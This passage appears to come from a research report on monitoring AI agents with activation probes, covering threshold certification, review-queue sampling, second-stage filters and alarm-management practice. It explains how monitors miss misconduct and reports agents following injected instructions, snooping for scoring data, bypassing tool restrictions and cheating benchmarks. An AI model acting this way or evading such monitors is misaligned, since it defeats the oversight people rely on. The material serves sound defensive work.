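These are minimums, and they do not depend on the quality of the probe. With fewer episodes, no finite threshold can be certified, and the correct response is to raise no alarms and collect more data. Half of the company's alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, but certifying that rate takes nearly 4,300 harmless episodes.

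With more than the minimum number of episodes, the developer can set the threshold at the second- or third-highest score. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, its true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, or tends to be lower if scores tie. The developer picks the largest r for which the 95th percentile of that distribution is within the limit. For 100 episodes and a 5% limit, r is 2. The fifth-highest score would give about 5% false alarms on average, but the rate could plausibly be as high as 8.9%.

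The certificate holds only if the calibration episodes are drawn independently from the same population as the episodes the monitor will later score, so ten runs of one task do not count as ten episodes. Someone also has to confirm that the episodes are harmless, which is slow for hundreds of transcripts. At the company's base rate, an unchecked random sample of 299 episodes has about a 26% chance of including at least one harmful episode. If a harmful episode has the highest score and sets the threshold, false alarms stay within the limit, but the probe will miss every harmful episode that scores lower.

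### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao tested whether probes with good AUROC values still work once somebody has to set a threshold. The audit fixed certified thresholds for limits of 5% and 10% before looking at the test results, and covered four tasks:

- recognising high-stakes requests from the user's input
- predicting, before the first word of the response, whether a small Llama model will refuse a request
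- predicting whether an AgentDojo agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result
- predicting whether a browser agent will fail a task in ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tests built on customer-management software

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible information, a probe on activations, and the two combined. The table shows selected results. In the first two tasks, the unit is one input or request. In AgentDojo, it is one attack case, which the agent attempted ten times.

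| Task and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last-token probe | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
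| AgentDojo, mean-activation probe | 0.922, per attempt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The mean-activation probe on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instruction. This can happen because a strict threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring harmless cases, which barely affect AUROC. Suppose every harmful case scores 0.90, 98 harmless cases score below that, and two harmless cases score 0.99. The AUROC is 0.98, but the certified 5% threshold for 100 harmless cases is the second-highest harmless score, 0.99, and no harmful case exceeds it.

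The change of unit also contributed to the gap. The 0.922 is for single attempts, but detections and false alarms are counted per case, with up to ten attempts in each. Each harmless attempt is another chance for a high score, which pushes the threshold up. When Gao recalculated the results with only one attempt per case, the monitor of visible information detected 36% of harmful cases at the 5% false-alarm limit, up from 5% with up to ten attempts. The 36% figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 14 harmful cases.

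False alarms also exceeded the 10% limit on AgentDojo. The last-token probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the other two main monitors in 15 each (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the last-token probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of doing this badly. Gao used different user tasks for calibration and testing, and the test tasks evidently produced higher scores on harmless attempts, though the agent and the code were the same. A company could see the same effect when customers start giving its agents new kinds of work.

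ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23 independent harmless units for calibration, but at least 29 are needed to limit the false-alarm rate to 10%, and 59 to limit it to 5%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which a careless writer could have reported as a false-alarm rate of zero.

The results for the first two tasks are more encouraging. Adding activations to visible information raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. Gao had required in advance that a monitor detect 80% at both limits, and neither did, but that was a project rule and a company might accept less. Some test requests in the refusal data had also appeared in training. On the 762 requests that had not, the combined monitor detected 71% and 77% at the two limits.

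Gao also tried training the refusal probe to do well only at low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse probe for that limit. However, Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

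The audit is better evidence of how thresholds can fail than of how often they do. The four tasks are not a random sample, both agent tests used a single layer of one seven-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo had only 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. The AgentDojo monitor scored only the moment just after the malicious instruction arrived, so the result is little evidence about pooling scores over a long episode. Gao did not measure how much work the alarms would make for reviewers, what is lost when an agent is blocked, or whether anybody could have used the alarms.

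### Alarms while the agent is still working

An online monitor could use one fixed threshold and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests this rule with two ways of setting the threshold. One has the same kind of guarantee as Gao's certificates. The other keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular developer's rate may exceed it. If k of n harmless calibration episodes raise an alarm, the average version requires (k + 1) / (n + 1) to be no more than the limit. It needs at least 19 episodes for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit, while Gao's method needs 59 and 299. With 100 episodes and a 5% limit, the average version allows the fifth-highest score as the threshold, while Gao's method allows only the second-highest.

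The average version detected more, as expected. It may well be the better choice for a review queue, where a month with 6% false alarms instead of 5% is only an inconvenience. The stricter certificate makes more sense when an alarm automatically halts the agent.

A more elaborate method accumulates evidence across steps. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failing run by their likelihood in a successful one, and updates this ratio at each step. A score twice as likely in a failing run doubles the ratio, so five such steps in a row raise it from 1 to 32. If the ratio is exact, Ville's inequality guarantees that a successful run has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however many times the monitor checks. An alarm set at 20 therefore goes off in at most 5% of successful runs. In practice the ratio has to be estimated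 from data, so *E-valuator* also sets a certified threshold using the highest ratio reached in each successful calibration run.

Sadhuka and colleagues report that their method, e-valuator, detects more failures than a threshold on the raw score across six datasets and three agents. Schirmer and colleagues found less of an advantage. On mathematics problems, their stricter single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the certified version of e-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The version of e-valuator that relied on Ville's inequality alone exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models tested. On harmful conversations, each approach detected more than the other on one of two datasets.

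The choice of score mattered more than the choice of method. Detection was close to 100% on the dataset where the scoring model had been trained for the task, and below 80% on the other. None of the scores came from probes on long agent runs. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for any drift in scores as the step number increases. If scores for harmless steps drift upwards during an episode, most false alarms will come from long episodes.

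Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used a different threshold at each round to save computation by stopping agents that were going to fail. They placed linear probes after each of the first six rounds and limited the share of successful episodes that the whole series could stop by mistake. They call the share of successful episodes allowed to continue "recall", so a recall of 90% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 10% per episode. Limits on each round don't determine the overall rate, because two checks that each pass 98% of successful episodes will together pass 98% if they stop the same episodes and 96% if they stop different ones.

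Ruan and colleagues searched 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted mistakes among the six rounds. In a text-based crafting game with their best-performing model, the chosen division saved 60% of the generated tokens at 90% recall. The best single check saved 40%. Equal limits at every round saved 8%, because they used up permitted mistakes in rounds where the probe's scores carried little information. Across all 24 combinations of model, environment and recall target, average recall stayed within one standard deviation of the target. A developer monitoring for misconduct could probably also benefit from varying the threshold by step, for example with a stricter threshold for early planning steps and a looser one for steps that send money or change permissions.

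The recall figures would not suit a review queue, though, because a 10% false-alarm rate would send the company's reviewers about 1,000 harmless episodes a day. Certifying 99% recall takes 299 successful episodes, as many as certifying a 1% false-alarm limit, because both use the same formula. The episodes in these tests also lasted at most 20 rounds, and the probes predicted failure, which is much more common than misconduct.

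A developer can instead certify that the threshold catches, say, 90% of harmful episodes, and accept however many false alarms result. At 95% confidence, this takes at least 29 harmful calibration episodes, all of which the monitor must detect. Collecting even 29 can be hard because real misconduct is rare, and episodes staged by experimenters may score differently from real ones.

A false-alarm rate per episode means little for agents that run for weeks without a clear end. As Song explains, a developer can instead set a minimum for the average time until a false alarm, or limit the chance of one within a fixed period. At 500,000 steps a day, an average of 5,000 steps between false alarms produces 100 false alarms a day. The guarantee a threshold provides also depends on how the evidence is accumulated. With a threshold of 100, an exact evidence ratio that starts once has at most a 1% chance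 of ever raising a false alarm. A cumulative sum of such evidence, which keeps restarting, guarantees only an average of at least 100 steps before a false alarm, which is the length of two of the company's episodes.

### Drift and recalibration

A threshold can stop working when the model, the tasks or the monitor changes. A new version of the model may produce different activations for the same text, and new tools or longer episodes change the range of scores that harmless activity produces. On AgentDojo, new tasks alone raised the false-alarm rate to twice the intended level, and a new planner had a similar effect on Kumar and colleagues' monitor. Ruan and colleagues advise using newly labelled episodes to update both the probe and the thresholds after such a shift. It therefore makes sense to recalibrate before a new model, tool or pooling rule goes into use, though changes in what customers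 ask for are harder to plan for.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as another alarm problem, in which a statistic computed from a stream of results triggers an alarm when it moves too far from its baseline. The daily number of alarms is an obvious statistic to use, since nearly all of the company's 107 alarms are false and the count is therefore a good measure of the false-alarm rate. If alarms occur independently, the count will usually vary by about 10 from day to day. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5% would bring it to about 157, which would stand out on the first day.

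The daily count is much worse at revealing a loss of detection. If the probe stopped detecting harmful episodes altogether, the count would fall from 107 to 100, which is well within ordinary variation. Even under these ideal conditions, distinguishing that fall from chance with any confidence would take nearly three weeks. The developer would do better to rerun a fixed set of known harmful tasks on each new model version and check that they still raise alarms.

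The threshold has to be recalibrated on a fresh random sample of harmless episodes, including the many that never raised an alarm. Episodes that reviewers have dismissed as false alarms already have labels, but they were reviewed only because they scored high, so a threshold set on them would be far too high.

Frequent recalibration also weakens the certificate. Each 95% certificate covers one threshold, and Gao notes that it does not extend to a series of redeployments. If a company recalibrates every month with a new sample, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve thresholds exceeds its limit could be as high as 46%. The company can demand higher confidence each time, which requires more labelled episodes, or accept that a threshold will occasionally exceed its limit and monitor the number of alarms.

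## Choosing which episodes a person reads

The invented company's 107 daily alarms just fit within its reviewers' capacity of 110. At a large AI company, alarms can far outnumber the episodes that people read. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) conclude from Anthropic's reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, after other models have filtered and summarised the flags. That is about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the rule that picks those 50 greatly influences what people see.

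Reviewers can read only a fixed number of episodes. Reading some episodes catches harm the same day, while reading others mainly shows the developer what the probe misses or provides labels for retraining it. The evidence on how to divide reviewers' time among these uses is mostly arithmetic, along with companies' accounts of their own pipelines and tests against known labels. No controlled study seems to have compared what reviewers catch under different selection rules.

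### Five ways to fill the queue

If reviewers read the highest-scoring episodes first, it is hard to find a rule that catches more harm the same day. If the probe ranks episodes well, the company's reviewers will find about seven harmful episodes as they work through the alarms. But high scores often come from groups of similar episodes. If forty agents are removing the same malware from forty servers, reviewers may spend ten hours confirming forty times that the job is legitimate.

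Uncertainty sampling picks the episodes whose scores are closest to the threshold. The developer learns more about where the threshold should be from labels on these episodes than from a label on an episode that scores 0.99, so the method is useful for collecting training data but poor for catching harm. With 110 readings centred on the threshold, reviewers would read the 55 lowest-scoring alarms and the 55 episodes just below them, and leave the day's 52 highest-scoring episodes unread. They would also miss any harmful episode that scored close to zero.

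Random selection doesn't depend on the probe, so reviewers can find misconduct that the probe was never trained to detect. However, nearly all the episodes they read will be harmless.

Stratified sampling divides the episodes into bands of scores and takes a set number from each. The developer can then see how the share of harmful episodes changes with the score. Episodes can also be grouped by customer, tool or type of task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for agents in training. Every one to three days, the researchers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 training environments. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, 441 in all, they rebuilt the work the agent had submitted and checked what it did. The scores were task rewards rather than probe scores, which suits a search for cheating because a successful cheat earns a high reward.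 Taking three sessions per environment stops one badly designed environment from filling the list, but it would miss a cheat whose reward was too low to reach the top three.

Finally, a developer can group similar episodes into clusters and have a reviewer read one from each. This would save nearly all of the ten hours spent on the malware jobs, but the reviewer could miss a harmful episode that resembles the harmless ones in its cluster. Suppose all seven real alarms fall into a cluster with 40 harmless server repairs. One random reading from that cluster has a 15% chance of finding a real alarm, so a reviewer who judges the cluster by one episode will probably dismiss all seven. Five random readings raise the chance of finding at least one to 57%.

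Clusters are more dependable for showing what agents are doing. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for clustering conversations, which recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. But misconduct often shares its topic with legitimate work, as the 5,000 transfer in the Cabo episode did. Anthropic pairs Clio with a second system that summarises individual interactions and flags harmful ones, including those with overt harms that its instructions do not describe.

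### Missed episodes and biased labels

Reviewers who read only alarms can measure precision but not the detection rate. If they confirm seven harmful episodes a day, their records will look the same whether the probe missed three others or three hundred. Harm can also go unnoticed for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic scanned the 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but did not find a January incident until August.

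Reviewing only the top-scoring episodes also distorts the labels available for retraining. About 6.5% of the company's alarms are harmful, which is 65 times the true base rate. The labels include none of the misconduct the probe missed, so a retrained probe will probably miss it again, and the next batch of labels will have the same gap. Labeling every unread episode as harmless would make this worse, because about 90 harmful episodes a month would enter the training data with the wrong label.

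Good labels are worth some effort. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic text to recognise situations where a model's output could have serious consequences, and tested them on six other datasets. In a post about the work, they report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97. They drew these examples at random, half of them high-stakes and half not, and labels from a queue of top-scoring episodes could help much less.

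### Estimating how many harmful episodes the probe misses

To estimate the number of misses, the developer has to give every episode some chance of selection and record what that chance was. Let πᵢ be the probability that the rule selects episode i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the reviewer finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. Adding up over the episodes that reviewers actually read gives:

estimated number of harmful episodes = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

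An episode with one chance in 100 of selection stands for 100 episodes. If the developer repeated the draw many times, a harmful episode with that chance would enter the sum one time in 100 with a weight of 100, so it would contribute 1 on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average if the reviewers' verdicts are right and every harmful episode has a πᵢ above zero. A queue of top scores sets πᵢ to zero for everything below the threshold, so the estimate omits any harmful episodes there, however many episodes reviewers read above it.

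Suppose the company reserves ten readings a day for random episodes from the 9,893 that raised no alarm. With the alarms, that makes 117 readings, so reviewers have to skip the seven lowest-scoring alarms. At the average precision of 6.5%, they would miss about one harmful episode every two days, and probably fewer, since the lowest-scoring alarms are the least likely to be correct.

After 30 days, the reviewers have read 300 unflagged episodes. If they found no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is about 1%, or 99 episodes a day. This is the same calculation as for certifying a threshold, where 299 episodes were enough for a limit of 1%. The true number is three misses a day, and at that rate reviewers would find none in 91% of months. Lowering the limit to about ten a day would take 2,995 readings with no misses found, or roughly ten months.

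A find would also be hard to interpret. Each randomly chosen episode represents 989 episodes, so a single find in a month would give an estimate of 33 misses a day. If reviewers wrongly judge even one harmless episode in 1,000 to be harmful, they will produce about 0.3 false finds a month from this sample, more than the 0.09 real ones expected. A second person should therefore check every find.

Reviewers can improve on this by reading more of the episodes just below the threshold. Suppose the 500 highest-scoring unflagged episodes contain two of the three misses, and the other 9,393 contain the third. The table compares ways to allocate the ten readings.

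| Ten daily readings | Expected finds in 30 days | Standard error of the estimate, in misses per day |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| 3 from just below the threshold, 7 from the rest | 0.38 | 7.5 |
| 8 from just below the threshold, 2 from the rest | 0.97 | 12.7 |

Taking eight readings from the band just below the threshold produces about one find a month, compared with one every eleven months for random reading. These finds are valuable as training examples. But the estimate of the total gets worse, because each reading from the rest now represents almost 4,700 episodes, so a single find there would add 157 misses a day to the month's estimate. The milder split has the smallest error, but even 7.5 is large when the true number is three.

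Oversampling near the threshold assumes that the probe was only slightly wrong about the episodes it missed, and that assumption can fail badly. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model with a hidden goal, their probe flagged the model's false denials to free-tier users no more often than harmless text. If all three of the company's daily misses were like that, reading eight episodes near the threshold and two elsewhere would catch one miss about every four years, compared with one every eleven months for random reading.

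Once a miss turns up, the developer needs to know what caused it. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for screening content quality, including a module that sorts the misses in an audit stream by cause, such as a badly calibrated score, a perception error by the model or an ambiguous policy. For a probe, a badly calibrated score might call for a new threshold, a perception error for new training data, and an ambiguous policy for clearer instructions to reviewers.

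The selection probabilities can also correct for uneven selection when the labels are used for retraining. If the developer divides each episode's contribution to the training loss by πᵢ, a randomly chosen unflagged episode gets a weight of 989, and an alarm that reviewers were certain to read gets a weight of 1. Weights this unequal can make training unstable because a few random episodes dominate it, so a developer may cap the weights and accept some bias. Weighting can't correct for episodes that had no chance of selection, because they have no labels.

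### Adding a second model before the reviewer

A second-stage filter lets the developer set a lower threshold without overwhelming the reviewers. Suppose the company lowers its probe's threshold until the probe flags 20% of harmless episodes and 95% of harmful ones. The probe then sends about 2,000 episodes a day to a larger model, which reads the transcripts and forwards 2% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones to reviewers. Reviewers receive about 49 episodes a day, of which 8.6 are harmful, instead of 107 with seven harmful. They can use the roughly 60 readings saved each day for random and stratified samples.

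These rates are invented, and the example assumes that the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If the second model tends to misjudge the same transcripts as the probe, it will pass more than 2% of the harmless ones.

McKenzie and colleagues' results support using a probe as the loose first stage. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text-reading model detected 55%. They consider neither good enough to act alone where false alarms affect users, but suggest that rates of 20% to 40% could be acceptable for a first filter. Detection is much higher at those rates. With the activations already available, their probes also needed roughly a millionth of the text-reading models' computation.

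McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. They ranked all cases by probe score, sent a chosen percentage around the median to the language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. When combined with the probe, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters did about as well reading 40% of the cases as it did reading all of them alone. Even a one-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the combined result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. No combination beat the strongest language model, which had 70 billion parameters.

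Selecting around the median would not work for the company. Half of the test cases in each dataset were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the probe was least certain. With ten harmful episodes in 10,000, the median episode is harmless, and the middle 20% might well contain no harmful episodes. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the rule for deployment either, because a high-stakes score would then be a reason to look further.

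The researchers' hand-written tests also suggest which errors a second stage can fix. The probe raised false alarms over signal words. It classed a question about leaving by an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A model that reads the whole text should clear most of these false alarms. Jokes, respectable phrasing such as "responsible money laundering", and pairing a harmful request with a harmless one lowered the scores of serious requests. Such a request never reaches the second model if its score falls below the first threshold. The texts were at most 4,000 tokens long, a fifth of the length of one of the company's episodes, so the tests are weak evidence of how often either error occurs in long agent runs.

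The second model can also be told to argue that a flag is wrong. During method development, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* had GPT-5.6 Sol write the best case that a flagged behaviour was absent, and then decide whether to overturn the original verdict. The researchers read the disagreements themselves and revised their instructions. Because GPT-5.6 Sol checked only cases already flagged as severe, it could remove false alarms but not find cases that had been missed.

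Each filter can remove harmful episodes before a person reads them. In the company's case, the second model discards about 1,960 episodes a day, roughly one of them harmful. That makes harmful episodes about eight times as common among the discards as among the episodes the probe never flagged, so some of the random readings should come from the discards.

Companies publish little about how often filtering removes episodes that a person should have read. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor misses little if employees notice only obvious cases.

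### Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed public account of SAE features selecting transcripts for human review comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic applied the method to transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It worked as follows:

1. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find SAE features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. Researchers added features that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
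2. At intervals during training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
3. It flagged transcripts whose maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. A pipeline built on Claude clustered the flagged transcripts and removed clusters in which the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as when the model was reading about deception or writing a deceitful character in a story.
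5. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

A percentile threshold controls how many transcripts are flagged, but it doesn't make the flags accurate. If the new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them whether or not anything is wrong. The total also grows with the number of features, much as false alarms add up over the steps of an episode. Much of the selection therefore probably happens in the clustering step, which removes whole groups at a time. A transcript in which an agent reads about a security hole and then uses it could be grouped with transcripts in which agents only read about one, and removed with them.

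Anthropic describes three of the flagged episodes. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security were active as the model, which was supposed to work in a web browser, used an application finder to run shell commands. In the third, the task required deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents internally as moral ones. The flag revealed a fault in the training setup as well as questionable behaviour, and a reviewer looking only for misconduct could have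 dismissed it.

These examples show that the pipeline can find episodes worth reading, but Anthropic chose them from many more, so they can't be used to estimate precision. Anthropic's description of the pipeline doesn't include how many transcripts were sampled or flagged, how many clusters were removed, or what share of flags proved real. It also doesn't mention any random check of unflagged transcripts or discarded clusters, which would be needed to estimate how much the pipeline missed. Anthropic used the same basic procedure for Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card also appeared in April 2026.

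### Comparing groups of agents without a probe

A probe can only rank episodes by concepts that somebody has thought to look for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, instead look for actions that are unusually common in one group of agents, such as those running a new model. Their tool, Hodoscope, has a language model summarise every action in two short lines, leaving out details such as file names. It turns each summary into a vector and places the vectors on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each group g and each point p on the map, it then computes:

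Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions around p. A large positive Δ marks behaviour distinctive of that group. Hodoscope orders the actions for reading by multiplying a weight based on Δ by each action's distance to the nearest action already chosen. Like cluster sampling, the distance factor keeps the list from filling up with near-identical actions.

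On three sets of coding tasks, Zhong and colleagues measured how far down the list the first confirmed misbehaving action appeared. The table gives the average position over ten repetitions.

| Tasks | Hodoscope | Density within one group only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, runs by the model iQuest | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Commit0 asks agents to rewrite code that has been removed from a real project. The tool helped the researchers discover that agents could copy the missing code from the project's earlier versions, a fault nobody had reported. After the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A text monitor might not have caught this kind of cheating. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from SWE-bench, it called the action routine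 until they gave it a report describing the problem.

The comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks are designed to be impossible to solve honestly. On the other two, density within a single group did almost as well. The positions also come from rules that recognised known cheats, not from reviewers' judgements. The researchers made each discovery after less than ten minutes of reading, but they had built the tool and had no comparison group of reviewers.

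Rare misconduct is harder for this method to find. Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that behaviour common to every group won't stand out. Cheating actions made up 1.1% of the target group on ImpossibleBench, but if each of the company's ten harmful episodes contains one harmful step, those steps make up only 0.002% of the day's total.

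Adding findings from Hodoscope to the instructions for a second-stage filter has also had mixed results. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the prompts of several text monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular cheats and rely less on its own broader reasoning.

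## Alarm rules and reviewer workload

Decades ago, refineries and chemical plants replaced panels of lights with computer screens. After that, adding an alarm took little more than typing in a value, and many plants ended up with more alarms than their operators could answer. Engineers responded by writing rules about which conditions should trigger an alarm, how urgent each alarm is and how many alarms one person can handle. A developer who sends probe alarms to reviewers can borrow some of these rules.

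This section relies on guidance from standards bodies, a regulator and trade groups, plus arithmetic on the invented company. The guidance is based mostly on experience rather than experiments, and none of it was written for people reading transcripts. The three main documents also overlap, so their agreement is closer to one body of opinion than to three. The International Society of Automation publishes ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted an earlier edition of it into IEC 62682, now *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and tried to stay consistent with EEMUA 191, an older guide from a British-based association of equipment users.

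### What deserves an alarm

ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. HSE, the British safety regulator, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out. According to HSE's *Control systems*, anything not worth the operator's attention should not be an alarm, and HSE suggests logging some of these events instead. The latest edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), also separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts.

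Plants apply this rule through a process called rationalisation. Before switching an alarm on, a team writes down the alarm's threshold, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how urgent it is. If the team can't name a response, it rejects the alarm. The table shows possible records for two signals from an agent.

| | Deception score is high while the agent sends a payment | "Awareness of being evaluated" feature is active |
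|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's decision | Cancel the payment and stop the agent, or let both continue | None |
| If nobody responds | The money may be lost | Nothing changes that day |
| Time available | Until the transfer settles | No limit |
| Result | Alarm | Log entry |

To complete the record, the developer has to turn a score into a decision for the reviewer. A reviewer knows what to do with the answer to "Should we cancel this payment?" but not with the answer to "Is the agent being deceptive?" High scores on malware text that an agent only reads could also go in the log, as could features that interest researchers but would never lead a reviewer to act. The daily number of alarms also belongs in a report to the developer. ISA advises plants against setting an alarm for a high alarm rate, because the rate is a performance measure that is more useful over a longer period.

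A developer can cut too many alarms. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published evidence in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and concluded that alarm reduction had worked less well than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping log entries visible on the transcript, so a reviewer who opens an episode because of one alarm can also see the weaker signals around it.

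### A few priorities, used unevenly

Most plants use three alarm priorities, which EEMUA bases on how severe the consequences could be and how soon they would follow. A probe score measures neither, so the priority should come mainly from what the agent can do and whether somebody can still undo its actions. For example, a score of 0.90 on an agent that is still sending money needs attention before a score of 0.99 on a finished test run in a sealed environment.

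For the invented company, the three levels might mean:

- High: harm may be continuing, or the chance to reverse it will soon pass. A reviewer looks at once and can stop the agent or revoke its passwords.
- Medium: the agent has acted, but the damage can be limited that day, for example by withdrawing code before customers receive it.
- Low: the episode is over and its effects are contained. A reviewer reads it within a few days.

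The standards suggest that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. For the company's 107 daily alarms, that would be about 86 low, 16 medium and 5 high. The split is a check on the ratings rather than a quota, because the true mix depends on what the agents do. If a third of probe alarms are rated high, either the agents are in a very dangerous position or the ratings are wrong.

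Alarm priorities tend to rise over time, perhaps because nobody wants to have given a low priority to an alarm that preceded an accident. In a student dissertation on one company's alarm records, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard's limit. With a limit of 5%, 25% to 30% of the invented company's alarms would be high-priority, or about 27 to 32 alarms, and reviewers could no longer tell from the label which five were urgent.

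### How many alarms one operator can handle

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), lists the published limits together. It credits them to ISA, IEC and EEMUA, though not every limit to all three.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
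| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for about a day or longer | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. The targets are not exact. EEMUA accepts up to ten stale alarms. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, treats one to two alarms per ten minutes as acceptable and calls for action only above three. ISA acknowledges that not everyone agrees with the numbers, and that they depend on the process and how complicated the response is.

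The reasoning behind the average rate is more useful to a developer than the rate itself. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant recover, so an operator can handle one alarm every ten minutes. Similarly, a reviewer who needs 15 minutes per transcript can handle at most one alarm every 15 minutes.

Actual loads can be far higher. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an incident at the oil company Esso in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes. Before a 2009 train collision in Washington, DC, a control system was producing about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits. People tend to report the worst cases, so these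 numbers are a poor guide to the typical load.

The invented company's 107 alarms a day, or about 21 per reviewer, take up nearly all of the reviewers' time, even though the daily total is small by comparison.

Plants with too many alarms often start by fixing the "bad actors", the few alarms that go off repeatedly and unnecessarily. This takes little effort and removes much of the load. The company's equivalent might be one type of server repair that produces a fifth of its alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests testing a proposed change against the past month's or year's alarms. This would be easy for a developer who stores probe scores, since a program can apply the new rule to last month's episodes, count the alarms and check that the known harmful episodes still raise an alarm.

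Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Once a reviewer confirms that a large malware clean-up is legitimate, the company could shelve alarms from that job for a day. But an agent that misbehaved during the clean-up would then go unnoticed, so the shelving should cover only the confirmed job and end automatically.

### Turning flickering scores into one event

A score that hovers around the threshold can cross it many times within a few sentences. Operators of industrial plants call this a chattering alarm and treat it with a delay, a deadband or both. With a delay, the alarm starts only after the signal has stayed high for some time. With a deadband, the alarm starts at one level and stops only when the signal falls to a lower one. Alarm floods are defined in the same way, beginning above ten alarms in ten minutes and ending below five.

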